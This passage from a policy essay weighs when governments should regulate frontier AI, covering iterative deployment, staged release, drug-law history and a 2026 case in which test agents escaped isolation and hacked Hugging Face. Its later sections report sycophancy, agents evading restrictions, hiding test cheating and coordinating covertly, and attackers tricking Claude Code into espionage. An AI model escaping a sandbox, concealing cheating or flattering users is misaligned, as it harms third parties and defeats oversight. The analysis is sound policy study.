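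Bommasani's group and Casper's group disagree more about how to judge the danger. Bommasani's group wants to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper's group replies that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. The Science article also warns against using training computation alone to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper's group thinks relying on computation alone matters little for process rules, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is probably true for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

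Neither group says how much evidence would justify blocking a release, and the Commerce Department had to make that kind of decision about Fable 5.

### A simple illustration

Some invented numbers can show what that decision depends on. Let p be the probability that a model will cause serious irreversible harm unless a rule stops it, H the size of that harm, and R the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Assume that the rule works perfectly if it comes in time. Waiting then has an expected cost of pH, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. A government should act now if

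pH > (1 − p)R

The first two rows of the table use p = 0.05 and R = 1 and change only the size of the harm. The last two rows keep H at 100 and change something the formula leaves out.

| Case | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Wait |
| H = 100 | 0.95 | 5 | Act |
| H = 100, but the government can't repeal the rule, so R rises to 10 | 9.5 | 5 | Wait |
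| H = 100, but a year of waiting settles whether the danger is real, and only a tenth of the danger falls in that year | 0.95 | 0.5 | Wait |

The third row is the power problem again, except that here the rule is what people can't change. A law creates work for auditors and compliance departments, and large companies may come to like it if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. An expiry date would help keep R low.

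The fourth row is the best case for waiting, but it depends on the year producing a clear answer and the government then acting at once. A clear answer is unlikely if companies can keep their test results private, and much of the advantage disappears if the government needs two more years to legislate.

The formula also requires a known value of p. With H = 100 and R = 1, the break-even probability is about 1%, so an adviser who estimates 0.5% would wait and one who estimates 5% would act. There may be no good way to tell which of them is right. Casper and his co-authors quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say of estimates for artificial general intelligence that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". The United Nations panel says that how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic remains poorly understood. Making H enormous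 doesn't solve this problem, because a large enough H would justify almost any rule at almost any value of p.

### Releases that developers can and cannot undo

A model behind a paid interface comes fairly close to what Collingridge recommended, because the developer can still correct it or switch it off. With such a model, a government can often safely wait and learn, as in the table's fourth row, provided someone has the power to order it switched off.

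Withdrawing a model still has limits. It doesn't undo a break-in that has already happened or stop anyone from using stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they thought that current security might not stop the most sophisticated attackers. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive with time. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after three days, when few customers could have come to depend on it. Two years after a launch, hospitals and banks may have built their systems around a model, and a sudden shutdown could do serious harm. The power problem therefore develops gradually, and lawmakers can slow it down, for example by requiring essential services to have a fallback.

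An open-weight model becomes hard to control on the day its developer uploads it. A website can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but a determined person can keep or find another one. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training and ignore any fix that the developer publishes. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that when people run a model on their own hardware, it is hard to collect data at scale on how they use it. A government that waits a year to regulate may still learn that the model is dangerous, but it can't apply what it learns to the copies that people already have.

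This doesn't justify banning open weights, because R can be large too. Small developers can adapt an open model to a minority language, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. If a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. Defenders of a particular release can fairly say that it adds little to what people can already download, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 10%, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

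Before releasing a capable open model, the developer has to test it as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did something like this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test addresses the right question, but it can miss dangers because an attacker may have better methods or more time.

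Lawmakers also get some advance warning. In early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so downloadable models will probably match what hosted models can do today within about a year. That makes the information problem easier than it was for the car in 1908, because regulators can study a dangerous capability while a company can still switch it off. But a year is too short for most legislatures to write a law from scratch, so the law would need to require testing already, and legislatures could use the year to decide which capabilities the test should cover.

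## The argument that rapid release is needed to learn about risks

Defenders of rapid release point out that a mandatory test can only look for dangers somebody has already thought of. They argue that nobody can predict how millions of people will use a model, so the safest course is to release it early, watch what happens and fix the problems before a more powerful model arrives. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. If the argument is right, a law that delays releases also delays the discovery of the risks that worried lawmakers.

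### Trial and error

The argument predates modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the precautionary demand that nobody try anything new until it is proven harmless. He argued that people find out what is safe largely by making mistakes, so a society that forbids those mistakes doesn't learn. Benefits and dangers also tend to come from the same thing. If a vaccine injures a few people and saves many more, a regulator who keeps it off the market prevents the injuries, but more people die.

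Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing specific dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers as they appear. He usually preferred resilience, because many predicted dangers never happen and the real ones are often unexpected. But he accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict with confidence and know how to prevent.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned this argument into a default rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Under his rule, people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want a restriction make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and governments can deal with most problems later. He makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

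OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company hopes that deploying weaker systems first will avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right" and help the law catch up by giving governments time to put regulation in place. The AI Act gives this argument some support, since European negotiators settled its duties for general-purpose models only after millions of people had had the chance to try one through ChatGPT.

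Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) made explicit the assumption that AI progress is continuous. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, each model is good practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But lessons from a weak model may not apply to a strong one if progress comes in a leap.

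The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar policy for different reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, lists measures such as protecting democratic institutions and building the technical skills needed for good defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands, is infeasible. A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society.

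These authors disagree about a good deal. Thierer's rule limits what a government may forbid, while OpenAI's policy concerns what a company chooses to do, and a company can hold a model back even in a country with no AI law. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal doesn't require rapid release, since a hospital needs good backups whenever the next model comes out. It also requires a lot from governments, which have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Downes highlights the follow-up essay's main objection to its own plan, that resilience needs action and money from far more people than nonproliferation does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in the law journal Jotwell points out, so citing it against AI regulation in general is a misreading.

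Wildavsky's theory also does not fully fit frontier AI. Trial and error works best when many people make small, separate trials, so that one failure hurts few people and the others can learn from it. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week by the spring of 2025, so an update to the model behind it is closer to one enormous trial.

Rapid release makes people safer only if some risks don't appear until a model is widely used, the early harms are small and reversible, developers notice and correct them, and the lesson comes before the next, stronger model.

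### Risks that appear only in wide use

Good evidence supports the first claim. OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, but still acknowledged in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Some risks barely arise in a lab. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that a model's power to persuade or manipulate people is difficult to evaluate before deployment, which makes sense because persuasion depends on who is listening and what else they have heard.

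Models can also recognize tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behavior into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every traditional kind of test as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. Much of this difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer, so a good test score may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

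The obvious objection is that wide use and full public release aren't the same thing. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. The last column below assumes that each person has ten conversations with the model.

| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed | People needed |
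|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 million |

Even the sample required in the last row is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. A developer therefore rarely needs to release a model to everyone at once to get a large enough sample to learn about it.

The calculation overstates how much small releases reveal, though, because it assumes that early users resemble later ones. Even a very large test group of software engineers could miss a serious failure that occurs only with people in a psychological crisis, or only in Tamil. The formula also doesn't account for the chance that a failure happens but nobody notices it among 30 million conversations.

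Some effects also depend on mass use. If one employer's hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant, the damage is limited because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same model, the applicant may not find a job at all, and a trial with three employers would not reveal this. Defenders of release have a good argument here, but these effects take time to build up, so releasing a model a few months earlier doesn't necessarily reveal them before the next model arrives.

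### Small and reversible harms

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, before it knew how much harm to expect. In February it released a version with 124 million parameters and held back the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion came later that year. OpenAI went ahead with these partly because it had by then found minimal evidence of misuse, according to its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and partly because of what it had learned from research partners.

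The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been harmless, the smaller versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI could have done the partner research without any public release. It did have to release some version to see what strangers would do with the model, but it learned this from the smaller versions while the largest was still private. The case is therefore better evidence for staged release than for rapid release.

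In a later statement, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed this, saying the staged release was fully consistent with iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the statement tilts the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, OpenAI has adopted Thierer's burden of proof as its own safety policy. But OpenAI also says in the statement that it may restrict a model to trusted users or secure settings if its risks become unacceptable.

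That early harms are small was a fairly safe assumption in 2019, but it becomes less safe as models become more capable. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in 2023, when it wanted society to learn "while the stakes are relatively low" but warned that the balance between the benefits and risks of release could shift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already makes an exception to learning by release. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for one that reaches a "Critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

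*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Sudden change can still follow a gradual start. Years of harmless releases are some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but much weaker evidence if it has an ability that no earlier model had.

Wildavsky's followers can reply that holding a model back also does harm. Defenders want a model that can find security holes as much as attackers do, and a power company that gets it six months late spends those months with holes it could have found. This concern is serious, and it is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders. But it supports getting the model to defenders quickly, which a developer can do without releasing it to everyone. The case for rapid release fails outright for open weights,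 because nobody can recall the copies.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented test of whether developers notice and correct their mistakes began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day, so the update was fully withdrawn about five days after the rollout began.

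The episode is weaker evidence for iterative deployment than it first appears, because OpenAI had signs of the problem before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its prelaunch tests measured it. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' doubts.

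Sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to see it within a weekend, so the trial group must have met it many times. The trial had enough users, but OpenAI measured their approval, which was the wrong measure because people often enjoy flattery. If OpenAI had instead graded a sample of the conversations for sycophancy, a trial of the same size would probably have caught the problem. Full release added a great many user complaints, which were a poor substitute for measuring sycophancy directly.

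Real-world feedback was also part of the cause. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Feedback from users can therefore make a model worse and mislead its developer.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback. These are sensible changes, and OpenAI published a franker account than Microsoft did after the Bing Chat episode, though nothing required it to. The case shows only that a developer can correct a fault that is obvious, quick to appear and embarrassing.

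Companies' reports on misuse are another source of lessons about risks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group that it linked to the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers broke the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the attack in mid-September 2025, then banned the accounts and warned the targets.

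Testers could have discovered before release that this trick works, but not which groups would try it, whom they would attack or how much of the work they would hand over to the model. Release did provide that knowledge, but Anthropic got it by monitoring its own service. Monitoring would have worked just as well with a smaller group of customers if the attackers had been among them, and a serious spy agency might well manage to get in. The report can also cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught, and closing an attacker's account doesn't recover stolen files.

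There is wider evidence that corrections can work. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) drew on a collection of more than 1,400 prompts that people had used to get past chatbots' safeguards between December 2022 and December 2023. The number of these prompts fell after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, though attackers may have moved to methods that the collection didn't cover.

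### Learning before the next release

Five days is fast, but OpenAI was dealing with a harm that showed up in ordinary chats within hours. Slower harms can take longer to appear than the time between updates. In the year up to the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. If a year of daily conversations with a chatbot made some people less able to cope on their own, they would have talked to five or six versions of the model, and nobody could say which version did the damage or whether the current one still does it.

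Even for problems that appear faster, it can be hard to link a change in behavior to a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across OpenAI's GPT-5 series and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions after launch.

Research on social effects takes longer still. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman estimates that substantial work needs several weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI's tests did not keep up with changes in how people used ChatGPT. The company said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

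Release can also produce plenty of evidence that nobody learns from, because somebody has to read the reports. Cebrian and his co-authors note that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news, recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, over 500 a month by late 2023 and 844 in one month of early 2024. Part of that rise probably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. In the paper's simulation of a supervisor that receives more reports than it can handle, dealing with the most serious reports first reduced severe risks the most but neglected problems that ordinary users reported. Users who get no response may stop reporting.

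Defenders of iterative deployment have a reasonable answer to some of these objections. A lesson can be useful even if it isn't complete before the next release. Once a developer has a test for sycophancy, it can run the test on every later model, so tests accumulate even if each one arrives late. Developers can also slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

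However, competition discourages developers from slowing down. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, and to disclose any adjustment publicly. This is more honest than quietly dropping a safeguard, but it gives the least careful competitor some influence over how long other developers spend learning about risks. A law that applies to all developers could weaken that influence, at least among companies that sell in the same country.

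### Who bears the cost

People in medical trials normally agree to take part first. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it has admitted that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. Many users therefore probably didn't realize that the model advising them had changed. Some were presumably in a bad state, and the company later acknowledged that behavior like the model's raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The organizations that the spies attacked with Claude Code had even less say, because they could become targets without being Anthropic's customers.

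A follower of Wildavsky would point out that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as someone whose illness a better model would have diagnosed during a six-month review. This is true, but the harm depends on what is delayed. Users would have lost almost nothing by keeping the old GPT-4o for another month, while a month's delay could matter a great deal for a model that finds flaws in hospital software. The case for rapid release should therefore not treat personality updates as equally urgent as medical advances.

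Asking for volunteers solves part of the problem, because volunteers know they are trying something unfinished and can stop. But they can't consent on behalf of others who might be harmed, such as a bank whose computers a volunteer decides to attack. Protection for those others has to come from limits on what the model can do, or from someone who will pay for the damage.

### Learning with fewer people exposed

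OpenAI's most detailed recent case for iterative deployment involved no public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a limited group of staff used a model that could work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into restrictions, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept looking for a way around them, which OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company withdrew the model, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. It then restored limited access.

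OpenAI reads this as support for its policy, and it does support learning from use. But it also suggests that a developer can learn things from a few closely watched users that it can't learn from tests, without releasing the model to the public. Internal use can also cause harm. In 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

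By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had moved a long way from "release and learn". Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*) and called for mandatory national rules. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now applies trial and error to law as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules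 as capabilities grow.

Developers can also learn about a new model's risks before releasing it, by using conversations with earlier models. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut the conversations off after a user message, had a new model write the next reply and used another model to grade the replies for misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

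The method is promising but not yet dependable. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that the calculator fault would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, its predictions were no better than assuming that each misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. A million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The method also needs conversations from an earlier product, so it can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. This need for earlier data partly supports the case for iterative deployment, because someone had to release the earlier models to get it.

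Outsiders can do a rougher version of this. The same researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but it is a weak basis for approving or blocking a release.

Outside testers also have less of a stake in the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can see things the public never would. But they are there by invitation, and a tester whose findings embarrass the company may worry about not being invited back. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, addressed a similar problem in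 staged releases by suggesting that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it over unflattering results. The third party would also choose a wider mix of people than the developer might, which would partly address the problem of the unrepresentative test group.

Staged access also has drawbacks. People outside the early group wait longer for a useful tool, and a developer that picks the group can favor its business partners over their rivals. A small, friendly group may also misuse the model too rarely for the developer to learn much about that risk.

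These drawbacks are modest if the stages are short. A developer could release the model to 30,000 users, then 300,000, then 3 million, before opening it to everyone. By the table's arithmetic, each new stage would give the developer a good chance of finding failures ten times rarer than the previous stage could. At two or three weeks per stage, the process would take six to nine weeks. The developer would still miss harms that develop slowly, such as any that appear only after a year of daily use.

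## Why laws are drafted after incidents

Staged release can limit how many people a new model harms, but legislators rarely require it, or any other safeguard, until something has gone wrong. They were similarly late to regulate oil tankers, medicines and banks. Sometimes legislators didn't know about the danger. Often, though, they had known for years and somebody had already written a bill, but they had no pressing reason to take it up before hundreds of others.

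### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters give lawmakers a reason to act. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers, so an industry has little chance to settle the matter quietly.

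Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that Congress's reaction depends on whether organized people are ready to use the event, as well as on the amount of damage. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals ready, while hurricanes had much less of one. An accident can also lead to a law without killing anyone. Congress had been deadlocked for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

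John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why it helps to have a proposal ready. Drawing on four years of interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine their favorite solutions whether or not anyone has asked for them, and elections and the public mood change what can pass. A law becomes likely when the three streams meet and open what Kingdon called a policy window. An accident can open the window, but it seldom stays open long enough for anyone to write a good proposal from scratch. People who already have a proposal therefore look for a problem to attach it to.

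The chance to pass a law after an incident fades partly because the public loses interest. In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, grows enthusiastic about solving it, realizes what the solution would cost, and then gets bored. By then, another issue has usually taken over the news.

If these accounts are right, legislatures respond to a biased sample of dangers. They would be more likely to act on a break-in by an AI model, which has a date and a victim, than on a chatbot that slowly makes some of its users less able to cope. The chatbot might harm far more people, but it would make a poor focusing event because the harm doesn't happen on a particular day.

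### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell but not its safety, which no law required it to check. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Carol Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because it was named Elixir Sulfanilamide. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to stop the sales.

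President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths. But reformers had put the original bill before Congress five years earlier, in 1933, and it had been stuck there for most of that time. After the deaths, Congress added a rule that manufacturers had to show a new drug was safe before selling it.

The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, a large share of whom died soon after birth. The United States mostly escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug. Even so, the FDA counted 17 affected American children, some of whose mothers got the pills from doctors in the manufacturer's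 trials.

The Washington Post published Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments 87 days later. Again, the bill was older than the scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly because he thought their prices were too high. The scandal helped revive his bill after other senators had weakened it, but the final law left out his main measures against high prices.

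The best-known part of the 1962 law requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked quite well as a sedative but harmed fetuses. Kelsey had kept the drug off the market using the safety rule from 1938. Other parts of the law, such as tighter control of drug trials and a duty to get patients' consent, were more relevant to the disaster. The 1962 law may well have been a good one, but a crisis can lead legislators to pass a measure that the crisis itself does little to justify.

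### For and against crisis laws

A disaster gives legislators better evidence than a forecast does. In the spring of 1938, they knew which chemical had killed people, how many had died and which gap in the law had allowed the deaths. That made it hard for a company to argue that safety tests were a needless burden. This may be the main political advantage of reactive law, because an industry that opposes a rule is usually better organized than the people the rule would protect.

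Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks legislators make bad law after a crisis. Her main example, in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), is the law Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Romano compared several of its requirements for company boards and auditors with the research available at the time and found little evidence that they would prevent fraud. Congress had adopted existing proposals with little scrutiny because few members wanted to appear soft on fraud.

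Besides acting in haste, legislators tend to regulate the last event, although the next one may look different, and a rule adopted in a panic can stay in force for decades. Even a popular reactive law may do harm that nobody sees. In a 1973 study of the 1962 drug amendments, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half, without a clear improvement in their quality. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that Britain had one too, so the law was probably responsible for only part of it. This kind of harm is unlikely to prompt new legislation, because the patients who would have benefited from a missing drug never appear in the news.

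Romano proposes that Congress pass crisis laws for a fixed term, such as five years, and be required to review the evidence before renewing them. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objects in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that investors are organized only briefly after a crash, while the financial industry is always organized, so the industry would still be lobbying after the public had lost interest in the law. Robert Prentice and David Spence (2007) think the research on Sarbanes-Oxley supports the law better than Romano allows.

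Coffee has the stronger argument about the United States at present. A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it, and Congress passes only a few percent of its bills, so an automatic expiry date there is close to a scheduled repeal. Romano's remedy would suit a legislature that reliably votes on renewals, but Congress could still require a review of the evidence without letting the law lapse.

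Another objection to reactive law is that somebody has to get hurt before lawmakers act, which is harder to fix with better drafting. How much that matters depends on whether the first disaster is small enough to recover from. In 1937, FDA inspectors traced nearly all of the toxic Elixir Sulfanilamide, about 234 of the 240 gallons, which no doubt saved many lives. A government can't track down the copies of an AI model in the same way once its weights are public. If the first serious AI disaster were a pandemic, the evidence it provided for the next law would not make up for the harm.

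### Learning from near misses

Near misses provide evidence of danger with the least harm. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the government to set up a confidential system in 1976, run by NASA, to which pilots and controllers can report their mistakes so that others can learn from them before they cause another disaster.

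AI has no equivalent with the same reach. Researchers mostly use public incident databases, which depend heavily on news stories. Giampiero Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines the role of such incidents in the path to AI regulation, so it is a reasonable place to look for Birkland's pattern. However, the incidents that reach the news aren't a fair sample. A reporter can find a car crash or a deepfake of a politician fairly easily. When an AI agent escapes a company's test environment, the traces are on the company's own computers, and the company decides whether to disclose them.

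Companies also have an incentive to keep quiet, since one that reports ten incidents looks worse than one that reports none. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Andy Kim worried at a September 2026 hearing that policymakers don't know the full scale of incidents with AI agents, because many may never become public. Mandatory reporting would treat honest and secretive companies alike. A member of the House had introduced a possible solution, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on June 25, three weeks before the public learned of an incident that would have strongly supported the case for it.

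### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the system. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do, and had tried to isolate the test from the internet. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

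No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any of its public models. The damage was modest for a cyberattack, but the event came close to meeting Birkland's definition because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and showed that much greater harm was possible.

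The public also learned later that OpenAI had missed chances to stop the compromise of Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 700 of them took part in the compromise, and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests.

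Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic eventually described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The timing of these disclosures suggests that the breach made companies search their records, or at least made silence riskier. Either way, the number of publicly known incidents probably rose faster than the number of actual incidents.

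Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, called the breach the bill's trigger. That can't be quite right, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted the discrepancy, although its headline confuses drafting with introduction. The sponsors already had a draft bill when the disclosure provided an example of the problem it was meant to solve.

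| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff see an alarm and let the test continue | −19 |
| July 13 | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act | −3 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 5 |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the bill | 7 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 41 |
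| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | 56 |
| September 16 | A senator blocks a different kill-switch bill | 62 |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 76 |
| November 26 | The House bill is still in committee | 133 |

By September, attention to the events of July should have been fading. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) connects the renewed pressure partly to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week and accused both his employer and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. A second event can apparently create another chance to legislate when the first didn't hold attention for long enough.

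### What the bill would cover

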